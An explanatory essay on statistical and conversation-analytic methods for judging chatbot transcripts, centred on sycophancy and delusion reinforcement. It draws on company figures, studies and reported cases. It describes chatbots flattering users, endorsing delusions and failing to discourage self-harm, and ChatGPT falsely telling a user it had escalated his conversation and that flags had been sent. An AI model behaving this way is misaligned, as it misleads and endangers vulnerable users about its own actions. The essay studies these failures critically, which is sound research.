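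Repetition matters because a random drift can easily coincide with one change of treatment, but is much less likely to reverse each time the treatment changes. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, advise randomizing the order of treatments where possible. A finished transcript has no planned schedule of treatments. It may contain natural switches, for example if the user moved back and forth between two models, and a rate that rose and fell with each switch would be far more convincing than a single rise. But users choose when to switch, possibly because of how the conversation is going. To test a cause properly, someone has to control the switch, for instance by replaying the conversation with one message changed.

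## Comparing the transcript with other conversations

Replaying a conversation with one message changed can show what that message did, but the analyst needs a base rate from other conversations to tell whether the conversation was unusual. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user in 85% of its replies in harmful conversations and in 60% of its replies in ordinary ones. A single agreeing reply is only 85/60 ≈ 1.4 times as likely in a harmful conversation as in an ordinary one. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, seeing one agreeing reply raises the probability that the conversation is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.4 in 1,000.

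An analyst can't multiply by 1.4 again for every further agreeing reply, because replies in one conversation are not independent. A better approach is to treat the conversation's overall rate as one observation and count how many ordinary conversations reach it. That count depends on both the average rate in ordinary conversations and how much the rate varies between them. The table assumes that ordinary conversations' rates follow a bell curve around 60%, and that half of the harmful conversations exceed 85%. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, so 50 of those exceed 85%.

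| Standard deviation of ordinary rates | Ordinary conversations above 85% | Harmful share of all conversations above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | about 90 | 36% |
| 15 points | about 4,800 | 1% |

Although the averages are the same, a rate above 85% is a useful warning sign with the smaller spread and almost worthless with the larger one.

### Agreement in ordinary use

People agree at different rates in a debate, a job interview and a chat between friends, so no single human rate could serve as the norm. Ordinary chatbot conversations are a closer comparison. The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that it obtained through the Internet Archive. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the newspaper found about 17,500 replies that affirmed the user's beliefs with an opening such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as opened with a word such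 as "no" or "wrong".

Most replies opened with neither kind of word, since the two groups total about 19,000 replies and the 47,000 conversations contain at least 47,000. The counts therefore don't mean that ChatGPT agrees in ten replies out of eleven. If the conversations averaged five replies each (an invented figure), about 7% of replies opened with a "yes" and fewer than 1% with a "no".

The ratio of ten to one is also weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks. People often ask a question to confirm what they already suspect. If users' suspicions are right ten times out of eleven, a perfectly accurate chatbot will answer "yes" ten times as often as "no".

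Gizmodo points out that the collection has its own selection bias, because it contains chats that users had shared. People probably share conversations they find impressive, funny or alarming more often than requests to fix a spreadsheet. Gizmodo adds that the chats probably took place before OpenAI tried to correct ChatGPT's sycophancy, so they may be a poor baseline for a newer model.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an LLM to rate how far a chatbot agreed with or validated the user's stated position, from 1 (clearly disagrees) to 9 (strongly agrees), which makes models easier to compare. The researchers rated whole conversations from an experiment, as well as different models' replies to the same 60 opening messages (30 tasks with two leanings each). They found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

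They treat any rating above the midpoint of 5 as a sign of sycophancy, but a chatbot could also score above 5 by agreeing with a user who is right. Having two leanings for each task helps, because a chatbot that strongly agrees with both is probably not judging either on its merits. But an average rating can't be converted into a percentage of agreeing replies, since an average of 6 could mean that every reply scored 6, or that half scored 9 and half scored 3.

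### Selection by outcome and by content

Analysts usually study a transcript because the conversation ended badly or because parts of it are striking. A service with enough users will produce some very striking conversations even if nothing unusual is going on.

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Suppose 1% of those messages belonged to conversations in which the user wrote 50 messages and received 50 replies. That makes 500,000 such conversations a day. If each reply independently had an 80% chance of agreeing with the user, the chance of 50 agreeing replies in a row would be

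0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014,

or about one in 70,000. ChatGPT would still produce about seven of these conversations a day and 2,600 a year. A reader who saw only one of them would reasonably think that the chatbot was incapable of disagreement, when in fact it disagreed in a fifth of its replies.

Extremes are far more common when the rate of agreement differs between conversations. If the chance of agreement is 90% in half of the conversations and 70% in the other half, the average is still 80%, but about 1,300 conversations a day contain nothing but agreement, 180 times as many as before. Almost all of them come from the half with the higher rate. Finding one such conversation is therefore weak evidence of the model's average. The conversation can still be harmful, since the user reads the same 50 agreeing replies even if ordinary variation produced them.

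Selecting transcripts by outcome distorts a comparison less than selecting them by content. If a researcher collects the transcripts of everyone who went to a certain hospital after a chatbot crisis, without looking at what the chatbot wrote, a high rate of agreement is a finding about those patients, and the researcher can compare it with the rate for similar users who had no crisis. But if a journalist picks a transcript because the chatbot kept agreeing, the high rate results from that choice. Published cases often involve both kinds of selection, because people notice a conversation after a bad outcome and publish it for its striking quotations.

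Selection can also create a false trend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They looked for changes over a year in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Potentially harmful patterns became more common in this sample, increasing sharply around June 2025.

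The researchers caution that the mix of conversations people choose to rate may have changed. For instance, if models make fewer simple mistakes, users will submit fewer complaints about them. If the number of rated conversations fell from 100 to 50 as a result, and five were troubling in both cases, the troubling share would double without any change in how often such conversations occur. The researchers also found the increase within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't fully explain it, but they do not attribute it to any single cause.

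### Population figures and their units

AI companies can sample ordinary conversations directly, which avoids much of this selection. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of problem. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations from March and April 2026.

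| Source | Behavior | Rate | Counted among |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | messages |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | messages |
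| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% | conversations |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | 9% | conversations seeking personal guidance |
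| Anthropic | Sycophancy | 25% | guidance conversations about relationships |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | 38% | guidance conversations about spirituality |

The 0.07% and 0.076% are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who showed possible symptoms in a given week. The 0.076% from Sharma and colleagues is the share of conversations in which, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. If each Claude user had ten conversations a week, those conversations could involve as few as 0.076% of users or as many as 0.76%, depending on whether the same people had the problem every time or a different person did each time.

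A weekly rate can't be read as a yearly one. When 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly figure is also 0.07% if they are the same people every week, but about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if they are different people each week.

Per-message rates are lower than per-user rates because most of an affected person's messages are about other things. If affected users write as much as everyone else, dividing the per-message rate (0.01%) by the per-user rate (0.07%) shows that about one in seven of their messages contains signs. If they write five times as much, the share is one in 35. The 0.01% is also rounded, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%. The same division doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's per-message rate includes implicit signs, while its per-user rate counts only explicit ones.

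How a transcript was selected matters when an analyst compares it with the population. In the study by Moore and colleagues, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. That is 1,550 times OpenAI's rate of 0.01% across all messages, but close to the one in seven that might apply to the users OpenAI flagged. The definitions differ, so neither comparison is sound, but the second at least compares two groups selected for having a problem.

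Different units may also explain why two estimates of how often people discuss their emotions seem to conflict. Gizmodo reports that the Post found such discussion in about 10% of conversations, while OpenAI put the share of such messages at under 3%. If 3% of users' messages were emotional, independently of one another, 11% of conversations with four user messages would contain at least one. Conversely, a conversation can be worrying as a whole even if a coder would mark none of its messages individually. OpenAI describes signs of risk that only become clear over several messages as hard to detect.

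Anthropic's 9% is also a share of only the conversations in which users sought personal guidance. The company sampled a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 of this kind. Nine percent of those is about 3,400 conversations, or 0.5% of the 639,000. That 0.5% is not an overall rate of sycophancy, because it leaves out any sycophancy in the other conversations.

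We also can't conclude from the 9% that Claude was far less sycophantic than the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs, which were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. The users in those logs had all reported harm, and the two studies defined sycophancy differently. The 9% is also a share of conversations rather than replies. A whole conversation is more likely to contain at least one instance than a single reply is, so Claude's rate per reply could be much lower than 9%.

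In both studies of Claude, rates vary widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for one of their three kinds of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore mostly describes technical work. Someone studying a conversation about a spiritual awakening should compare it with other conversations about spirituality, where Anthropic found sycophancy about four times as often as in guidance conversations generally.

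Anthropic suggests that Claude's sycophancy rate is high in relationship conversations partly because users push back more. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Given that nine-point difference, pushback in six more conversations per hundred would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, but its frequency alone can't explain a rate of 25%.

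Companies also publish results on difficult test cases, which are not base rates. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 raised compliance with its guidelines from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations. Failures on this test fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but OpenAI estimates a 65% drop in challenging mental health conversations in real use. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

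All of these figures depend on the companies' own classifiers, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so an analyst could apply the same definitions to a transcript. The comparison would still be inexact unless the analyst also used the same model to code the transcript, but it would be much better than comparing results from two unrelated codebooks.

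### Comparisons an analyst can construct

Population figures rarely cover the exact behavior in question, so analysts often have to build their own comparison. The simplest option is to use other conversations between the same user and the same model, matched for length and topic. An analyst with 19 such conversations can add the suspect one and rank all 20 by rate of agreement. If the suspect conversation were no different from the rest, it would rank first one time in 20. This calculation doesn't hold if the analyst picked the suspect conversation for its flattery, because it would then almost certainly rank first.

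Conversations from before the suspect one are better for comparison, because some chatbots remember earlier conversations and the suspect one may have influenced those that followed. Even if the conversations match perfectly, the result applies only to this user.

Researchers can use an LLM to simulate different users. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 806 tasks in six areas, including health, finance and travel. Simulated users with different personalities brought the same task to each model. In five of the areas, each simulated user continued from the same saved opening, which consisted of the first question and the model's reply. The study included a user with no assigned personality as a reference, and separately checked whether the simulated users had stayed in character.

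The same design would suit a study of sycophancy. One simulated user could seek praise, another could ask for objections, and a third could be neutral. If the chatbot agreed with them in 80%, 45% and 60% of its replies, averaged over many tasks, the differences would show how much the user's manner affects agreement. Sharing the first reply makes the comparison between users fairer, but it can also shift all three rates together, for example by raising them if that reply is unusually favorable. Researchers can reduce this effect by saving several first replies to each opening.

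*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses pairs of simulated conversations in which the user becomes increasingly distressed, with a delusion in only one conversation of each pair. The choice of model predicted safety failures better than anything else. When distress was mild, delusions made the models more likely to intervene, with an odds ratio of 1.62, which would raise a 30% chance of intervening to about 41%. But in some smaller open-source models, delusions suppressed intervention almost completely. These models could recognize the user's distress when asked about it directly, so the problem was how they acted on it.

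Matched pairs like these are good evidence about how a delusion affects a model's replies, because little else differs between the two versions. They are weaker evidence about real conversations. *DelusionEval* points out that real logs develop from each user's circumstances over a long time, and that they may be hard to reproduce in simulations.

### Fresh replies from a saved point

An analyst who has the real transcript can instead cut it off just before a reply and have the model generate several new replies from that point. The new replies share the same history but don't affect one another, so they are independent *given that history*, and the ordinary formula for the standard error applies.

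Sharma and colleagues used this kind of sampling to study what Anthropic's training rewards. They drew 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 360 invented conversations designed to prompt it to take over the user's judgment. If 24 of 32 replies sampled at one point in a real transcript agreed with the user, the model's estimated chance of agreeing there would be 75%, give or take 15 points. With 200 replies, the margin would be six points.

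Sampling can show whether an alarming reply was typical or rare. Suppose a chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking medication. If 150 of 200 new replies sampled at the same point do the same, the chatbot has a strong tendency to do so there. If only two do, the user was unlucky, although a 1% chance of such a reply is still a serious fault in a product with millions of users. Either result applies only to that point in the conversation. To estimate the average over the whole transcript, the analyst should sample several replies at each of many randomly chosen points and treat each point's average as one observation.

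*DelusionEval* split real logs from users who had reported harm into stretches of up to 20 messages and had other models write one new reply to each user message in turn. Each test continued from the original log, so a model's new reply never influenced what followed. An LLM coder scored the new and original replies with the same codes.

| Behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, fresh replies | GPT-5.4, fresh replies |
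|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Attachment to the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies, yet its fresh replies were much less sycophantic. The researchers had chosen stretches that showed the behaviors they wanted to test, and a new reply from the same model will usually be less extreme than one chosen this way. A company could easily present such a result as an improvement, even though selection alone can produce it.

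This effect can be large. Suppose every reply has a 40% chance of being sycophantic, and researchers keep only stretches of ten replies in which at least six are sycophantic. The original replies in these stretches will be sycophantic 64% of the time on average, but fresh replies will be sycophantic only 40% of the time. This gap is about as large as the real one for sycophancy in *DelusionEval*, even though the model in the example hasn't changed. Missing features of the original service, such as its hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations, could also have contributed to the real gap. Repeating the test on randomly chosen stretches would separate the two explanations.

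For the same reason, GPT-5.4 should be compared with the fresh GPT-4o replies. Its rate of delusional content is 69% lower than theirs, which is still a large improvement, though smaller than the 82% drop from the original replies. Not every model did better on every code. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 9.9%, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant tests, compared with 25.0% for the original replies and 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

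The amount of history also affects the result. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An analyst who tests a model on only the last few messages of a very long conversation may therefore underestimate how badly it would have behaved given the whole conversation.

Fresh replies show what a model tends to do at a given point, but not how often users reach that point. The number of people affected depends on both. If one user in 10,000 reaches a point where the model encourages a delusion half the time, one in 20,000 will receive that encouragement there. If one user in 100 reaches a point where it does so 1% of the time, one in 10,000 will receive it, twice as many. Testing only the first point would miss the more common problem.

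Two models can also differ in how often they lead users to the saved point. Suppose a user gets there only after five favorable replies in a row. If an old model replies favorably 90% of the time and a new model 50% of the time, 59% of the old model's users will reach that point, compared with 3% of the new model's. If both models then encourage the delusion equally often, a test that starts from the saved point will show no difference, even though the old model's users are about 19 times as likely to get there. To detect this difference, researchers must start conversations from the beginning with each model, or count how often each model's users reach such a point in ordinary logs.

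## What close reading of a single case can establish

A single conversation can prove, even without a base rate, that a behavior is possible or that a claim about all conversations is false. Close reading can sometimes also show the steps that led to a behavior, although this is harder.

### Proofs and counterexamples

ChatGPT's promise to escalate Brooks's conversation to OpenAI proves that it could mislead a user about its own abilities. Proving this required evidence from outside the transcript, which does not show what OpenAI's systems can do. Nolan reports that Adler found the promise so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left the company, and that he had to ask OpenAI.

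ChatGPT told Brooks that "multiple critical flags" had gone to OpenAI from their session, and Nolan writes that none of this was true. But Landymore reports, citing Adler, that ChatGPT can't tell whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation automatically, so some flags may have existed. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Nolan's, that ChatGPT promised something it couldn't do and reported flags it couldn't know about. Both articles call this lying, but the transcript doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

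A single case can refute a universal claim. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026 over weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT in which he came to believe that he was Jesus. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after he said he worried that he was delusional. If the logs are genuine, they refute the claim that ChatGPT always changes course when users voice that worry. Brooks's case refutes the claim that chatbots always reinforce delusions, since Google's Gemini helped him break free of his.

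People can easily rescue a universal claim from the Lines case by weakening "always" to "nearly always", but testing the weaker claim requires counting.

### Tracing the steps

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that Brooks's chatbot reassured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real. They also report that he repeatedly asked for confirmation, at one point checking that ChatGPT wasn't just hyping him up. That suggests a loop in which he doubted, asked, received reassurance and carried on. A reader couldn't tell this from the count alone, which would also fit a chatbot that kept volunteering praise.

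To trace how a conversation unfolded, an analyst needs the exact order of its messages, which secondhand accounts often blur. Two Futurism articles, for example, differ on the order of one exchange between Brooks and ChatGPT, and only the transcript would show which order is correct. In one article, ChatGPT promises to escalate the conversation, Brooks asks for proof, and ChatGPT then claims that his words had automatically triggered an internal flag. The other, by Landymore, puts the demand for proof before the promise. In the first version, Brooks challenged a false promise and got a more detailed falsehood in return, whereas in the second, his demand may have prompted the promise.

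### Single-episode analysis

Conversation analysts have a method for this kind of reading. Schegloff (1987), in *Analyzing Single Episodes of Interaction*, spends most of the paper on one remark at a backyard picnic in Ohio. Curt, the host, is talking to his friend Mike about car races. He says that Al, a driver, is "about the only good regular out there" and rushes into asking whether Keegan still goes out. Mike replies that Keegan does and is doing well this year.

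Someone coding the words alone would probably mark Mike's reply as agreement. But on the video, Mike starts shaking his head before Curt finishes his first sentence. Schegloff argues that Curt saw a disagreement coming and guessed which driver Mike had in mind. Curt's question about Keegan let Mike disagree about Al by saying yes. Mike then names another good driver, as he would if he thought Curt was wrong. Gary, who hadn't exchanged such signals with Curt, objects outright that his brother-in-law races there too.

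Clift and Mandelbaum recommend asking of each utterance, "Why that, now?" The answer has to cover what the utterance does, how the speaker built it and where it comes in the sequence. A headshake doesn't always mean "no". Later at the picnic, Mike shakes his head while saying "Oh yes", because he is rejecting Curt's suggestion that some vintage cars aren't original. Schegloff reads the earlier headshake as disagreement partly because it comes just as Curt is finishing a judgment that calls for agreement or disagreement.

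The analyst then checks each reading against how the next speaker treats the utterance. The classic argument for this check appears in Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's 1974 paper, *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. People show one another how they have understood what was just said, and an analyst can use the same evidence. When Curt asks whether Al races regularly, Mike's wife Phyllis adds that Al also *wins* nearly every Saturday. Her remark shows that the difference between racing and winning mattered to someone at the table, not only to the analyst.

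The last step is to look for *deviant cases*, which don't fit the account. Schegloff's early study of telephone calls began with the rule that the person who picks up speaks first. It held in 499 of 500 calls. In the exception, the caller spoke first after a silence. The people in that call had also managed to start a conversation, and Schegloff wanted to know how. He concluded that the ring is a summons and the first "hello" answers it. A caller who gets no answer summons the other person again by speaking. This account covers all 500 calls and explains why the original rule usually works.

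Schegloff allows analysts to use context only where they can show that the participants treat it as relevant. An analyst following this rule couldn't use a user's later hospital stay to interpret a message from the first day.

### A short exchange, worked through

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I've found a pattern in the primes that nobody has noticed." The chatbot replies, "Fascinating! Have you tested it on larger numbers?" The user writes, "So you agree it's new," and the chatbot answers, "Yes, and it could be important."

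The user opens by announcing a discovery and inviting a reaction. The chatbot shows interest, but asks a question that leaves open whether the pattern is real and doesn't address whether it is new. The user doesn't answer, which is noticeable because a question calls for an answer. Instead, the user credits the chatbot with an opinion it hasn't expressed. The chatbot then confirms that opinion and drops its question.

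An analyst might have read the chatbot's question as a tactful challenge. The next message shows that the user didn't treat it as one, so it failed to slow this user down. A coder might label both replies as agreement and report a rate of 100%. Close reading also shows that the user introduced the claim of agreement and the chatbot accepted it.

The analyst searches the transcript for other places where the user sums up the chatbot's view this way. Suppose there are 12, and the chatbot confirms the summary in 11. In the remaining case it declines, and the user's message includes a list of numbers that break the pattern. The first account, that the chatbot confirms whatever view the user attributes to it, is wrong. A better account is that it does so unless the message contains evidence against that view. This fits all 12 cases, but the analyst devised it after seeing them. To test it, they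 could add contrary evidence to some of the other 11 messages and generate new replies.

### When the next speaker is a language model

The next-speaker check works well when the next speaker is the user. If the user responds, "So you agree it's new," that is good evidence of how they took the chatbot's reply, or at least of how they chose to treat it.

A reply is less reliable evidence of what an earlier message meant when the chatbot wrote both. Suppose the user sums up the chatbot's earlier message with "So you agree it's new," and the chatbot says yes. A person who had only asked a question would probably object to that summary, so a person's "yes" would be some evidence that they had meant to agree. A chatbot that tends to go along with its users might say yes either way. The analyst can test this by changing the user's message to "So you think it's already known" and sampling 50 replies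 to each version. If the chatbot confirms each summary about 45 times, its "yes" is almost no evidence of what its earlier message conveyed.

Researchers have begun to apply conversation analysis to chatbots, and they disagree about how much carries over. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) argues that the sequential organization of conversation, in which each turn makes certain next actions relevant, also structures computing with language models. This argument is conceptual, and even if it is right about how exchanges are organized, it doesn't show that a chatbot's reply is a reliable sign of understanding.

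*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) studies *repair*, the practices people use to deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. In one example, the model DeepSeek points out a problem in the user's question but still gives a wrong answer, which it corrects only after the user objects. If a person pointed out the problem, that would suggest they had understood it and would take it into account. The study finds that each model tested was unreliable in its own characteristic way beyond a single turn, so an analyst can't assume that an apology or correction means the same thing from two different models.

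It isn't always clear who the next speaker is, either. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) rereads the journalist Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. At one point, a message from Sydney appeared and then disappeared. Roose called this a safety override, but the paper suggests treating it as repair, with the system detecting inappropriate talk and removing it. Roose pressed on, and an argument followed, as often happens between people when one rejects the other's attempt at repair.

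This reading describes the course of the argument well, and for that purpose it may not matter which program deleted the message. But a separate filter may have deleted it, in which case the deletion is not evidence of how the language model "understood" its own words.

### Many predictions from one case

Close reading can show that a user's doubts faded after the chatbot reassured them, but not that the reassurance caused the change. The psychologist Donald Campbell once dismissed single-case studies with no comparison as having almost no scientific value, but he softened this view in a 1975 article, *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study*. He argued that a good theory makes many predictions about the same case, and that a careful researcher abandons the theory if most of them fail.

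Suppose the theory is that a chatbot's reassurance sustained a user's delusion. Then the user's doubts should fade after reassuring replies and last longer when the chatbot is unavailable. Beliefs that the chatbot disputed should weaken sooner than those it endorsed. The user should cite the chatbot's replies as evidence in emails to friends, and details of the delusion should appear in the chatbot's messages before they appear in the user's.

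A rival theory is that the user was becoming ill anyway and the chatbot made no difference. If each of these five predictions had a 50% chance of coming true under that theory, the chance of all five coming true would be 1 in 32. This calculation is valid only if the analyst wrote the predictions down before checking them and the predictions are independent. Their independence is doubtful, since a week without sleep could make several come true together.

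Some causes leave a recognizable mark on their effects. *Hermeneutic Single-Case Efficacy Design* (Elliott, 2002) takes this idea of "signed causes" from a book by Campbell and Thomas Cook. If a user starts telling friends about "the lattice" a day after the chatbot introduced the term, the chatbot almost certainly supplied that part of the belief. The user might still have developed a delusion under another name without the chatbot's term.

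### Elliott's search for rival explanations

Elliott developed his method to find out whether psychotherapy had helped a particular client. The researcher first collects a detailed record, including questionnaires, weekly ratings of the client's problems, interviews about what changed, and notes or recordings of the sessions. They then look for direct evidence that therapy caused the change, of which Elliott lists five kinds:

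- the client credits therapy with the change
- the changes match specific events in therapy
- the weekly ratings vary with what the therapist did
- long-standing problems improve once therapy starts
- an important session comes just before a lasting shift

Elliott wants at least two of these before going further. The researcher then has to make a good-faith case for eight other explanations. In four of them, the client didn't really improve: the apparent change is trivial or negative, or it reflects a statistical artifact, an attempt to please the researcher, or wishful thinking. In the other four, the client did improve, but because of their own efforts, events outside therapy, biological causes such as medication, or the effects of taking part in research. Therapy counts as a cause only if these explanations can't fully account for the change, even together.

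Elliott applied the method to "Paul", a depressed man of 49 who had 39 sessions. Paul's average distress rating for his main problems fell from 4.44 to 2.44 on a seven-point scale, but two broader questionnaires showed no reliable improvement by the end of therapy. Elliott found three of the five kinds of direct evidence. He found no support in the weekly ratings, because only two of their 63 correlations with the therapist's methods were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. He concluded that therapy had helped with a narrow set of problems, alongside Paul's own efforts and events in his life.

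The evidence that therapy helped Paul is weaker than that conclusion suggests. One large drop in distress came right after the first session, too early for therapy to be a likely cause, and Paul had recently had a helpful talk with a friend. All three measures showed reliable improvement six months after therapy, but by then Paul had survived a life-threatening illness that he said gave him a greater sense of focus. Elliott also did the interviews himself and suspected that Paul may have held back criticism to avoid offending him. He reports all of this, so readers can use his evidence to challenge his conclusion.

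The same search would improve many accounts of harm from chatbots. Rival explanations for a user's crisis include an earlier illness, drugs, lack of sleep or a divorce. Transcripts rarely contain enough to rule these out, so the analyst would need medical records, messages to other people and interviews with family. The user's first few messages can also help, because grandiose ideas that were there before the chatbot's first reply can't have come from that conversation. If the user is suing the company, their account of the cause needs extra scrutiny, as Paul's did.

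### The research jury

Bohart, Shenefiel and Alejandro (2021), in *What Can We Learn About Therapeutic Change From Case History Data?*, model their method on jury trials. Several "jurors" study a detailed case record, take notes separately and then discuss the evidence until they reach a verdict. They give more weight to accounts from clients who mention a change unprompted, describe concrete examples and admit what hasn't improved.

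The three researchers themselves acted as jurors in the case of a couple whose ten therapy sessions were on video. They found strong evidence that the couple's relationship had improved. They also concluded that therapy had contributed, but only by the civil-trial standard of "preponderance of evidence", which requires a claim to be more likely true than false.

The jury was hardly independent. Bohart was one of the three jurors, and the other two were his former students. All three had seen the video before and already believed that the couple had improved. Bohart tried to limit his influence by having the other two present their observations first. Jurors for a chatbot transcript, like blind coders, should not know the case.

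Jurors also need to hear the opposing argument. Elliott describes an earlier proposal by Bohart in which one team argues that therapy caused the change, another argues against that claim, and a research jury decides. A lawsuit over a chatbot already has two such teams, though each has an interest in winning.

### Do coders have to agree?

Bohart wanted to see whether his fellow jurors would converge by themselves, so he didn't train them to meet a standard of agreement. Many qualitative researchers reject such standards. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used method called reflexive thematic analysis, regard coding as interpretation that draws on the researcher's own perspective. They think that a text has no single correct coding, and that high agreement between two coders may show only that they have learned to read it the same way.

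Beach, in *Orienting to the Phenomenon*, supports this doubt with a study by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Two graduate students coded 1,582 folders from a psychiatric clinic to find out how it selected patients. When the instructions didn't settle a case, the students relied on what they already knew about how the clinic worked. Coders who do this can agree because they share assumptions, even if the codebook is vague. Beach applies the same criticism to conversation analysts, since they also code whenever they decide that two pieces of talk are instances of the same thing.

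Content analysts require coders to agree because they want other people to be able to reproduce their data. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on the method, recommends relying on codes that score at least 0.8 on his measure of agreement, which is similar to kappa, and drawing only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.8. The human coders in the study by Moore and colleagues had an overall kappa of 0.613, so they would probably score below the lower threshold on his measure.

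Much of this dispute can be resolved by making clear what the analyst is claiming. Suppose two people read the same 200 replies for signs that the chatbot is "seductive", and one marks 30% of them and the other 55%. If each writes an essay about how the chatbot draws the user in, both essays may be perceptive, and neither analyst needs to report a kappa. But if one of them reports that "30% of replies were seductive", readers will assume that another careful person would get roughly the same figure, which is false here. Braun and Clarke would be unlikely to report such a percentage, since they don't judge a theme's importance by how often it occurs.

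The same standard applies to frequency claims made without numbers. An analyst who writes that the chatbot "usually" deflected the user's doubts is claiming that it did so more than half the time, and should be able to say how they know.

Garfinkel's objection still matters for percentages, because coders on one team may share knowledge that isn't in the codebook. An analyst can check for this by giving the codebook to outsiders. If team members reach a kappa of 0.8 with one another but only 0.4 with the outsiders, the percentage depends on something the codebook doesn't explain. The team should then find out what the outsiders were missing, add it to the codebook and repeat the check with new outsiders and new messages.
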